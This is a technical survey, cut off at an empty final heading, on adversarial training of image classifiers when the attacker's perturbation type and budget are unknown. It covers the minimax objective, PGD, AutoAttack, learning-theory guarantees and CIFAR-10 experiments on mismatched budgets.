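# Adversarial training under real-world constraints and unknown attack budgets

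## What adversarial training requires the defender to decide in advance

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer alters training inputs so that the model gets them wrong, then trains it on the altered versions with the correct answers as targets. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers knew by 2014 that a change too small for a person to see could make a classifier give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a way to produce them quickly enough to train on. Developers have since applied adversarial training to malware detectors, fraud models and language models.

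Before adversarial training begins, the developer has to specify what kind of change the simulated attacker will make, how large that change can be, and how long the attacker will search for the worst one. Researchers usually take these settings from a benchmark, but the owner of a deployed system has to guess them.

### The objective and the perturbation set

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is on an input x with correct answer y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average, and their version became the standard one:

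min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of the objective is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. The perturbation set S contains every change the attacker is assumed able to make. If the loss is small for every δ in S, no allowed attack fools the model. The objective gives no guarantee for changes outside S, and the training data contain no information about where S should end. The threat model consists of S and assumptions about what the attacker knows about the model and what access they have to it.

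For images, researchers nearly always define S by a limit on the size of δ, written ε and called the budget. For language models, the budget may instead count attempts or added tokens. Three ways of measuring the size of δ are common, and CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, illustrates how much they differ. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each number takes one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1, so a change of one level equals 1/255.

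| Budget | What it limits | Most that one value can move | Movement if spread evenly over all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 | the largest change to any single value | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| ℓ2 ≤ 0.5 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 127 levels | about 2.3 levels |
| ℓ1 ≤ 12 | the sum of the absolute changes | all 255 levels, for twelve values | about 1 level |

Under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker can change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. An ℓ1 attacker can instead change a few pixels completely and leave the rest untouched.

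The figures in the table are conventions. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared results across the field's main leaderboard, which uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image discards anything finer. At the other extreme, Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. Much smaller changes can also make an image's label wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a small test in which people viewed CIFAR-10 images that an 8/255 attack had altered to fool a strong model. Estimated human accuracy was around 90%, because roughly one image in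 ten no longer fitted its original label. A defender can use these arguments to choose a sensible budget, but not to predict which one an attacker will use.

### A linear example

The effect of ε is easy to see for a linear classifier, because the worst attack has an exact formula. The classifier computes w·x + b and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. If the correct answer y is also written as +1 or −1, the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each input value by up to ε. The worst attack changes every value by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

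Classifier A has weights (2, −3, 1, −4) and b = −0.3, and the point x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1) has correct answer +1. The weighted sum is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, so the margin is 0.4. The absolute weights add up to 10, so an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can reduce the margin by up to 10ε. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker removes 0.31, which leaves a margin of 0.09, and the point is still classified correctly. At ε = 12/255 the attacker removes 0.47, the margin drops to −0.07, and the classifier gets the point wrong. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.04, a little over 10/255.

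Classifier B has weights (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and b = −0.4. Its margin on the same point is only 0.2, but the absolute values of its weights add up to 3. With no attacker, A has the larger margin. At 8/255, B is slightly ahead, 0.11 against 0.09, and at 12/255 it still classifies the point correctly, with a margin of 0.06. Adversarial training of a linear model amounts to ordinary training on these reduced margins, so the developer's choice of ε helps determine whether training favours A or B.

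The type of limit matters as much as its size. Against A, an ℓ1 attacker does best by changing only the input with the largest weight, which removes only 4ε, while an ℓ2 attacker removes about 5.5ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the damage grows with the number of inputs while ε stays the same. The effect is therefore milder with four inputs than in a large image, where many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% when they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

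### One training step with PGD

A deep network offers no such formula, so the developer has to search for the worst δ. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the allowed set. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments the budget was 8 levels, and training used 7 steps of 2 levels each. One colour value, originally 120, goes through a training step like this:

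1. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, say 125.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each value the direction that makes the model more wrong. Here suppose that direction is upward. Only the sign counts, so the value moves up by exactly 2, to 127.
3. It repeats the calculation at the new point. Another upward step gives 129, which is outside the permitted 112 to 128, so projection sets the value back to 128.
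4. After seven steps, with all 3,072 values moving at once, the attack stops. Training then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered image, with the original label as the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

For ℓ∞, each attack step is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. An ℓ2 attack uses the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the standard method inefficient for ℓ1 and designed a new attack that changes only the values with the largest gradients.

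To test whether PGD finds a point close to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. A theorem by Danskin supports updating the weights at the worst point, but its assumptions don't strictly hold for these networks, and the researchers relied on the fact that the loss kept falling.

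Training with a weak search can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. A network trained with a single large step at a large budget learned to handle the narrow set of images that this attack produces, but had no robustness to PGD. At smaller budgets, one step often came close to PGD's result, so the amount of searching that training needs depends partly on the size of the expected attack.

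### What the accuracy figures measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model answers correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still answers correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy has to be reported with the attack because the result depends on which attack is used. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy. At a budget of 8 levels, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. A measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because a better attack may find errors that this one missed.

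Many early defences looked good only because they were tested poorly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified two causes in PGD itself, its fixed step size and its usual loss function. If a network's output scores are very large, its confidence rounds to 100% and the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, even though the network may be just as easy to fool. The paper's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that flips the model's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than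 the original paper for all but two, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points.

AutoAttack has become the common test of robustness, and RobustBench, the public leaderboard behind Bunzel's comparison, lists an AutoAttack figure for every model. It ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy known for each, which sometimes comes from a different attack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the leaderboard lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. A model from Mądry and colleagues' work has 44.04% robust accuracy, and one from Bartoldson and colleagues has 73.71%.

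Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a standard attack can still miss weaknesses that a tailored one finds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of the defence and no restriction except the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already passed some adaptive testing. No single strategy worked on every defence, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test. On the leaderboard, MeanSparse, an operation that filters a trained network's internal signals, raised the 73.71% model to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the whole gain disappears under an attack adjusted to the filter, where the figure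 is 73.10%.

When attackers may choose among several types of change, the strictest measure is union accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under every attack type on a stated list. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 7. Accuracy is 60% against each attack, and so is the average, but union accuracy is 30% because only images 8 to 10 withstand both. Tramèr and Boneh argued that the worst case per input is the more natural measure for security, since an attacker will pick whatever works. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies, as *S2O* (2026) points out, and it can be far lower. The model in *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) has 28.40% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, and 18.23% against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union"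 for an average of two accuracies, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

### Three decisions that deployment makes hard

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so a cautious developer can't simply assume the strongest attacker imaginable and train for that. Bunzel looked up what ordinary training achieves on the architectures of 186 robust models. Where an exact match existed, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and budget. This loss affects ordinary use whether or not anyone attacks the model, so the developer's description of the attacker has to be roughly right.

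The type of attack is the hardest part to foresee. Tramèr and Boneh noted that defences tailored to one type typically give no guarantee against others and sometimes make the model more vulnerable to them. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gave the example of online advertising, where developers have to train a blocker on existing ads and advertisers can then alter the pixels of new ads to get past it.

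After choosing the type of attack to train against, the defender must still choose its size. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, observe that attack strength is rarely known in advance and may vary between inputs. They also observe that a fixed-budget model, trained at a single ε, does worse when the attack is larger or smaller than planned.

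The developer must also decide how much computing power to use, mainly by choosing the number of attack steps, each of which adds roughly as much computation as another ordinary training pass, as *Fast is better than free* (2020) explains. Model size also affects this decision. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn anything useful and give the same answer for every image, even though they learned the task through ordinary training. An attacker can use more steps than the developer had the computing power to train with.

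Four kinds of evidence can inform these choices. Proofs can cover every attack in a stated set, including attacks nobody has thought of, but most apply only to models and data much simpler than those used in practice. Laboratory experiments measure real networks under known attacks, so they are good for comparing training methods but less reliable as forecasts. Other tests require an altered malware file to still run, or an injected instruction to divert an AI agent, and so show whether an attack works under the constraints of the real task. Surveys and developers' accounts are the only direct evidence of what organisations do, but they seldom include a controlled comparison.

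## Theory: what can be guaranteed when the attacker's limits are unknown

In learning theory, a training procedure receives random labelled examples from an unknown source and picks a predictor. The predictor's robust error is the probability that a new example from the same source has an altered version in its perturbation set that the predictor gets wrong. A theorem then gives how many examples are enough to bring this error close to the lowest in a chosen class of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of one architecture. Many theorems also assume the realizable case, in which some predictor in the class has zero robust error.

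These theorems rely on steps that nobody can carry out exactly for a large network, such as finding the best set of weights. They are therefore better evidence of what information a defender needs than of how a particular network will perform.

### If the defender knows the perturbation set

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold predictor on a line answers 1 above its cut-off and 0 below. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold can label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so the VC dimension is 1.

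Without an attacker, the number of examples needed in the realizable case, where some predictor in the class is perfect, is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/τ. Here d is the VC dimension, τ is the error the developer will accept, and δ is the accepted chance that training fails. For years the best general bound for robust learning grew exponentially with d. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently reduced it to the bound for ordinary learning, for any perturbation set. The second paper also matches the ordinary bound when no predictor in the class is perfect.

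In its ideal form, adversarial training picks the predictor with the lowest robust error on the training examples. Montasser and two colleagues proved in 2019 that this can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1. Both 2026 papers instead use bagging, which trains many models on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Suppose each of 100 models has one weak spot in every input's perturbation set, and no two models share a spot. An attacker can always fool any single model, but at each weak spot the other 99 models answer correctly, so the attacker never defeats the vote.

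Hanneke and Shaeiri give a short proof that the weak spots differ enough. Each of their models trains on a random half, roughly, of the examples. If the vote fails on an example that none of the models trained on, at least half of them err at the same altered point. Any model that had trained on the example would get that point right. A model's errors therefore reveal which examples it didn't train on, and a class of low VC dimension can't produce enough different error patterns to reveal many. The vote fails in this way on at most 60d examples, however large the dataset. With d = 1 and 6,000 examples, that is at most 1% of the dataset.

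The drawback is that the number of training runs grows with the dual VC dimension, which equals d for linear classifiers but can reach 2^(d+1) − 1 for other classes, or 2,047 when d is 10. Montasser proved that with fewer runs than this, learning can fail no matter how much data the developer has. Hanneke and Shaeiri list it as an open question whether bagging helps adversarially trained networks in practice. The equality with ordinary learning also concerns the worst possible data source. For a particular source, robustness can still require more data, and adversarially trained networks often have much higher robust error on test images than on training images.

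Both methods take the perturbation set as an input. The developer has to supply it, and the results don't help with choosing it.

### Learning from an attack oracle

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) drops the requirement that the training procedure have a description of the perturbation set. Instead, the procedure can call a perfect attack oracle, a routine that takes a predictor and a labelled example and either certifies that no allowed change fools the predictor on that example or returns one that does.

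Whether this is enough depends on a second measure of the class, the Littlestone dimension, which is defined by a guessing game. In each round, an opponent names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent announces the correct label. At least one predictor in the class must fit all the announced labels. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force even the best learner to make.

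With 1,024 possible thresholds, the opponent picks a point in the middle and declares the learner's prediction wrong, which leaves 512 thresholds. Repeating this forces ten mistakes before only one threshold remains. If the threshold can be any real number, the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever. Thresholds on the real line therefore have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. Linear classifiers in general also have finite VC dimension, though not always 1, and infinite Littlestone dimension.

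The simplest procedure in the paper uses a learner that plays this game well:

1. Start with the learner's initial predictor.
2. Go through the training examples and call the oracle on each.
3. If the oracle returns a successful change, give the learner the altered input with its original label, and let it update the predictor.
4. Repeat until a complete pass turns up no successful change.

This procedure is close to adversarial training, with a perfect attack in place of PGD. In the realizable case, every successful attack is a mistake in the guessing game, so the number of updates can't exceed the Littlestone dimension. With a dimension of 10 and 1,000 examples, the procedure makes at most ten updates and eleven passes, or 11,000 oracle calls. The number of examples needed to do well on new data grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension.

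The number of examples needed by a more elaborate procedure in the same paper depends only on the VC dimension and its dual, but the number of oracle calls is exponential in both. Montasser's bagging result reduces the exponential factor to a polynomial one. The number of calls still grows with the Littlestone dimension, and some such dependence is unavoidable. To prove this, Montasser and colleagues used the thresholds contained in a class to build a long list of perturbation sets, each requiring a different predictor, and let one of them be the true set. The unaltered data look the same whichever set is true, so only the oracle can narrow the list, and the number of calls needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains lists of any length, so no fixed number of calls is enough. With a perfect oracle and no other knowledge of the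 attacker, a class is learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

The guarantee does extend to neural networks, but it isn't very useful there. Computers store weights with limited precision, so any real class of networks is finite, and a class of N predictors has Littlestone dimension at most log₂ N. For a network with ten million 32-bit weights, this bound is 320 million, so the guarantee allows up to 320 million updates.

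The oracle is the larger difficulty. Finding the worst change is generally intractable for a network, and PGD can miss successful changes. Somebody also has to program the perturbation set into the oracle, as Montasser and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who doesn't know what attackers can do can't build that oracle. The oracle model fits better when the true answer doesn't depend on what the developer knows, for instance if human testers can judge whether an altered image still shows the same thing.

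### Imperfect attacks and live attackers

Montasser and colleagues also studied two situations without a perfect oracle. In one, a deployed system faces a real attacker. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender sees the altered input, learns the correct label and updates the predictor. The total number of successful attacks is then at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever the perturbation set is and however the attacker's methods change, so the developer doesn't have to guess a budget in advance.

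This guarantee holds only if some predictor in the class withstands everything the attacker does and the defender learns the correct label after each successful attack. The bound limits only how many attacks succeed, so it would be of little use if a single success were disastrous. Montasser and colleagues also proved that, for thresholds, no learner can do much better, even when given the exact distribution of unaltered inputs.

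In the other situation, the developer trains the model before releasing it and has an imperfect attack, such as PGD, available during training. The procedure keeps updating the predictor until one version survives a long enough run of attacks, then releases that version. Its error will be low against future attacks from the same algorithm, but there is no guarantee against a stronger one. Error can be higher even when the stronger attack differs only in its number of steps, as it was for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

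Montasser and colleagues noted that standard adversarial training lacks even this limited guarantee. They described their own methods as considerably more sophisticated and perhaps not easy to implement.

### An unknown radius in a known family

Most developers know something about the attacker. For instance, they may be confident that changes to the input will be small in ℓ∞ norm but not know whether the limit is 4/255 or 12/255. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) models this partial knowledge by assuming that the true perturbation set belongs to a known family.

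The easiest family consists of nested sets, such as balls of every possible radius around each input. A predictor that withstands every change within radius 3 also withstands every change within radius 2. In the realizable case, training examples are therefore enough, without an oracle. The training procedure finds the largest radius at which some predictor fits all the training examples without a robust error, and uses that predictor. This radius is at least as large as the true one, because the true radius allows an error-free fit by assumption.

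The full proof applies the rule to many parts of the data and combines the resulting predictors by vote. The number of examples in the bound grows exponentially with the VC dimension. The search over radii takes comparatively little computation, since a binary search over 256 candidate radii needs about eight rounds of robust training.

This result depends mainly on the assumption of a perfect predictor, which networks don't come close to satisfying. Even the strongest CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard fail on about a quarter of test images at a perturbation radius of 8/255. With real data, "the largest radius that fits without error" may be zero.

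### The same data with two possible radii

Without a perfect predictor, examples alone are not enough. Lechner and colleagues proved this with a three-point example, adapted here to the number line. The only possible inputs are x = 0, x = 1 and x = 10. The correct label is 0 at x = 0, which has probability 0.4, and 1 at x = 1 and x = 10, which have probabilities 0.25 and 0.35. The attacker can move an input by up to either 0.4 or 2, and the developer doesn't know which.

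If the radius is 0.4, a threshold at 0.5 is perfect, because the attacker can move the input at 0 no higher than 0.4 and the input at 1 no lower than 0.6. If the radius is 2, the attacker can move the input at 0 to 1 and the input at 1 to 0, so no predictor can protect both. The best choice is to give up the rarer one. A threshold at 5 gets x = 1 wrong but protects the other two inputs.

| Predictor | Robust error at radius 0.4 | Robust error at radius 2 |
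|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Threshold at 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lowest possible | 0 | 0.25 |

Every predictor is at least 0.25 worse than the best possible at radius 0.4 or at radius 2. At radius 0.4 the lowest possible error is 0, and the least likely input has probability 0.25, so a predictor that makes any error there is at least 0.25 worse than the best. A predictor that makes no error at radius 0.4 must answer 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. An attacker with radius 2 can then make it wrong on both inputs, so its error is at least 0.65, which is at least 0.4 worse than the best.

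Collecting more data would give better estimates of the three probabilities but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the radius, because the unaltered inputs have the same distribution in both cases. The rule from the realizable case picks 0.4, the largest candidate radius that fits without error, and so sets the threshold at 0.5. If the true radius is 2, this threshold is much worse than the alternative.

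This is a small version of the developer's decision about ε. The data don't show whether guessing too low or too high is worse. That depends on how likely each radius is and how harmful each error would be, and the developer has to judge both.

### What an oracle or abstention restores

In this example, the developer can identify the true radius with one call to a perfect attack oracle. The developer submits the threshold at 0.5 with the input x = 0. If the true radius is 0.4, the oracle certifies the threshold on that input. If it is 2, the oracle returns a successful attack, such as moving x to 1.3, and the developer switches to the threshold at 5.

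Lechner and colleagues turned this into a general method for nested families. It lists the subsets of the training data that some predictor can fit perfectly at some radius, ordered by the largest such radius. It then uses the oracle to find where in the list the radii become large enough, and keeps the largest subset from there on. In the example, a failed certificate rules out the full dataset. The largest subset that some predictor can still fit perfectly at radius 2 is the pair x = 0 and x = 10, which has total probability 0.75 and gives the threshold at 5.

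The method works for every class of finite VC dimension, including those with infinite Littlestone dimension, so knowing the family helps a lot. It also extends to several nested families at once. A developer unsure of both the norm and the radius can train one predictor for each of the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, then use the oracle to choose among the four. Without the oracle, learning can fail with only two nested families, even if a perfect predictor exists. The method saves examples and oracle calls but not computing time, because the list of subsets can have up to 2ᵐ entries for m examples, too many to compile for an ordinary dataset.

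A different remedy, used by Lechner and colleagues, is to let the predictor abstain and to count abstention as an error only if the input is unaltered. One of their examples has two points with opposite labels, at −3 and 3. The attacker can move the left point by a distance a and the right point by a distance b, both unknown. A good threshold must lie between −3 + a and 3 − b, and this interval can be arbitrarily narrow. From each oracle call, the developer learns only that the threshold is too far left or too far right. As in the guessing game with real-valued thresholds, no fixed number of calls is enough.

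If the system can abstain, the developer can solve the problem without an oracle. The developer trains one predictor on the assumption that only the left point moves, which puts its threshold just below 3, and a second on the assumption that only the right point moves, which puts its threshold just above −3. The system answers where the two predictors agree and abstains between the thresholds. An attacker can make the system abstain by pushing an input into that region, but can't make it give a wrong answer.

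The same idea works for any finite number of nested families. For some classes, where all the predictors that fit the data agree on nearly every input, it works for every perturbation set. These results all assume that a perfect predictor exists. In the two-radius example, where none exists at radius 2, abstention does not help. A predictor with no error at radius 0.4 still has to predict a label at x = 0 and x = 1, and an attacker with radius 2 can move each of these inputs to the other's position.

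The scoring rule is also lenient. A spam filter or driving system that refuses to answer whenever an attacker interferes would count as perfectly robust, even though the attacker may want it to refuse.

### Tolerance for an imprecise radius

A developer who picks 8/255 usually has no strong reason to prefer it to 9/255. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, built this vagueness into the goal. The predictor faces attacks of radius r, but its error only has to come close to the best achievable at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)r:

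robust error at r ≤ lowest robust error in the class at (1 + γ)r + τ

With r = 8/255 and γ = 0.25, the model must withstand attacks of 8/255 about as well as the best predictor withstands attacks of 10/255.

The relaxation allows much simpler algorithms. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a two-step algorithm for the realizable case. The developer first trains a predictor robustly at the larger radius, 10/255. In use, the system answers each input with the predictor's majority answer over a small ball around that input, here of radius 2/255. An altered input lies within 8/255 of the original, so its small ball lies entirely inside the ball of radius 10/255 around the original. A wrong vote therefore means that the predictor is wrong on a whole region of the larger ball, not just at an isolated point. Errors on whole regions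 are far easier to rule out from a limited number of examples than errors at isolated points.

The difference between the two papers is clearest in high dimension. The 2023 paper's bound for its simplest method grows like (1 + 1/γ) raised to a power proportional to the number of dimensions. For γ = 0.25 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 5 raised to a power in the thousands. The 2025 bound contains only the logarithm of this quantity, a factor of about 4,900 before constants. A more complicated algorithm in the 2023 paper had already achieved something similar. Montasser's bagging bound does not depend on dimension or γ and does not require tolerance, but the bagging algorithm needs many training runs, while the 2025 algorithm needs one.

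Tolerance doesn't solve the problem of an unknown budget, because the algorithms still need r and γ as inputs. In the two-radius example, a developer could try to cover both cases with one tolerant guarantee by setting r = 0.4 and γ = 4, which makes the larger radius 2. The threshold at 5 satisfies this guarantee because its error of 0.25 at radius 0.4 equals the lowest possible error at radius 2. But if the true radius is 0.4, the developer has accepted a 25% error when a perfect predictor was available. A small γ allows for a small mistake in the radius without weakening the guarantee much, but a large γ mostly lowers the standard that the model has to meet.

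### Robustness to different types of attack can conflict

In the two-radius example, a predictor for the larger radius did no worse against the smaller one. This can fail when the attacks use different types of change. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple classification task in which a predictor cannot be protected against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y most of the time. The other k features are weak. Each is random noise with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√k. The ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, and the ℓ1 attacker can make changes whose absolute values sum to at most 2.

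Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, η is 0.02, and the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, which can move that feature by just 0.04. The ℓ1 attacker uses its whole budget to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to zero.

A classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite problem. For y = +1, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right about 97.7% of the time. The ℓ1 attacker can lower the sum by only 2, which barely changes its accuracy. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower it by 0.04 × 10,000 = 400, which moves the average to −200 and cuts accuracy to about 2.3%.

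Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier for this task, however complex, has an average error of at least 1/2 across the two attacks, so none does better than always answering +1. This is because the attacks can make the two classes indistinguishable. The ℓ∞ attacker can shift the weak features of an input of class +1 so that they look like those of class −1, and the ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature of an input of class −1. The two altered inputs then follow the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

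A second theorem covers ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. The attacker hides the strong feature by moving it to one of N positions, and the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks as N grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. An attacker can also mix types of change in a single input. Against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of ℓp change is no stronger than using the better one. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts can be strictly stronger than either, so a good union accuracy may still overstate protection.

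These theorems prove that a conflict can exist, but they don't show that it exists for photographs. The task has one strong feature and thousands of equally weak ones, and Tramèr and Boneh chose the budgets to match them. They acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. They hypothesize that networks rely on superficial statistics with some of the same properties, and their experiments with networks trained on several attack types also found a trade-off. If a developer is unsure of the attack type, adding another type to the training may therefore reduce protection against those already included.

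### Adversarial training with too little data

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that training at a generous budget, which a cautious developer might choose for better protection, can reduce protection as well as clean accuracy. This can happen even if the developer has guessed the attack's type and size correctly.

Clarysse and colleagues prove a theorem about a linear classifier with fewer examples than input dimensions. The first input value is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining values are noise. The attacker changes only the first value, by less than r/2, so the correct label can always be recovered. They call such attacks directed, because the attacks use the entire budget to remove the information that identifies the class. Training finds the classifier with the widest margin on the attacked examples.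 Robust error then rises steadily with the attack budget used in training, so ordinary training with no attack gives the lowest robust error.

Suppose there are 1,000 input values and 50 examples, r is 12, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the attacker can change the first value by 4.5. At the middle of the range that the theorem allows, its formula gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and about 31% after adversarial training against changes of that size.

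This happens because training on this attack has the same effect as moving every example towards the true boundary and then fitting the classifier as usual. The first value then separates the classes less clearly. In a high-dimensional space, 50 random examples also lie far apart in the noise directions, so the classifier can use noise to tell them apart. It relies less on the first value and more on accidental patterns in the training data. The classifier becomes less sensitive to the attack, but its ordinary errors increase by more than the errors caused by the attack decrease.

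The proof applies to linear models trained on noiseless data with fewer examples than dimensions, a setting very different from that of deep networks. It also covers only directed attacks and small ℓ1 changes, not the ℓ∞ changes that most image research uses. However, Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in networks. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, with an attacker who covers a 2 × 2 patch of the image with a black square, adversarial training gave higher robust error than ordinary training. On larger subsets, it gave lower robust error.

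## Experiments on attack size: one model for many budgets

The theorems do not show how much accuracy a real network loses when ε is guessed wrong. Hou and Liu measured this on CIFAR-10. They trained five copies of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, where 0 means ordinary training. They then attacked each copy at all five sizes with 20-step PGD. The figures below are accuracies in percent, and bold marks the best model for each attack size.

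| Trained at | No attack | Attack of 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.09** | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | **86.80** | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | **79.28** | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | **65.71** | **43.10** |

### What a wrong budget costs

The model trained at the attacker's actual budget usually does best. Hou and Liu repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and with WideResNet-28-10, a much wider network. The matched model came first in 24 of the 30 comparisons in all. In the other six, the model trained at the next larger budget came first, by at most 1.6 points.

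The likely reason is that a network can use many cues in an image, and some of them survive a change of 1/255 but not one of 8/255. Training at 8/255 teaches the network to ignore these fragile cues, because the simulated attacker can reverse them, so the network does not use them even when the attack is small or absent. A network trained at 1/255 still relies on them, and a stronger attacker can reverse them to cause errors. The linear classifiers A and B described earlier differ in the same way. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives a similar explanation for medical data, where models trained at 8/255 were consistently a little less accurate on ordinary test images than models trained at 4/255.

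Underestimating the attack size hurts robustness more than overestimating it. A model trained at 1/255 and attacked at 8/255 is 22.6 points worse than the matched model, while one trained at 8/255 and attacked at 1/255 is only 6.5 points worse. A model trained at 8/255 and attacked at 4/255 has no loss in this table. Overestimating mainly reduces accuracy on unaltered images, where the model trained at 8/255 is 11 points below the ordinary one.

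Clean accuracy keeps falling as the training budget grows beyond 8/255. *SORA* (2026) compares several fast training methods at larger budgets. With one of them, N-FGSM, clean accuracy was 87.40% after training at 4/255, 79.05% at 8/255, 69.36% at 12/255 and 61.20% at 16/255. Another, MultiGrad, had 74.87% clean accuracy at 16/255 but 0.00% robust accuracy.

### An apparent exception

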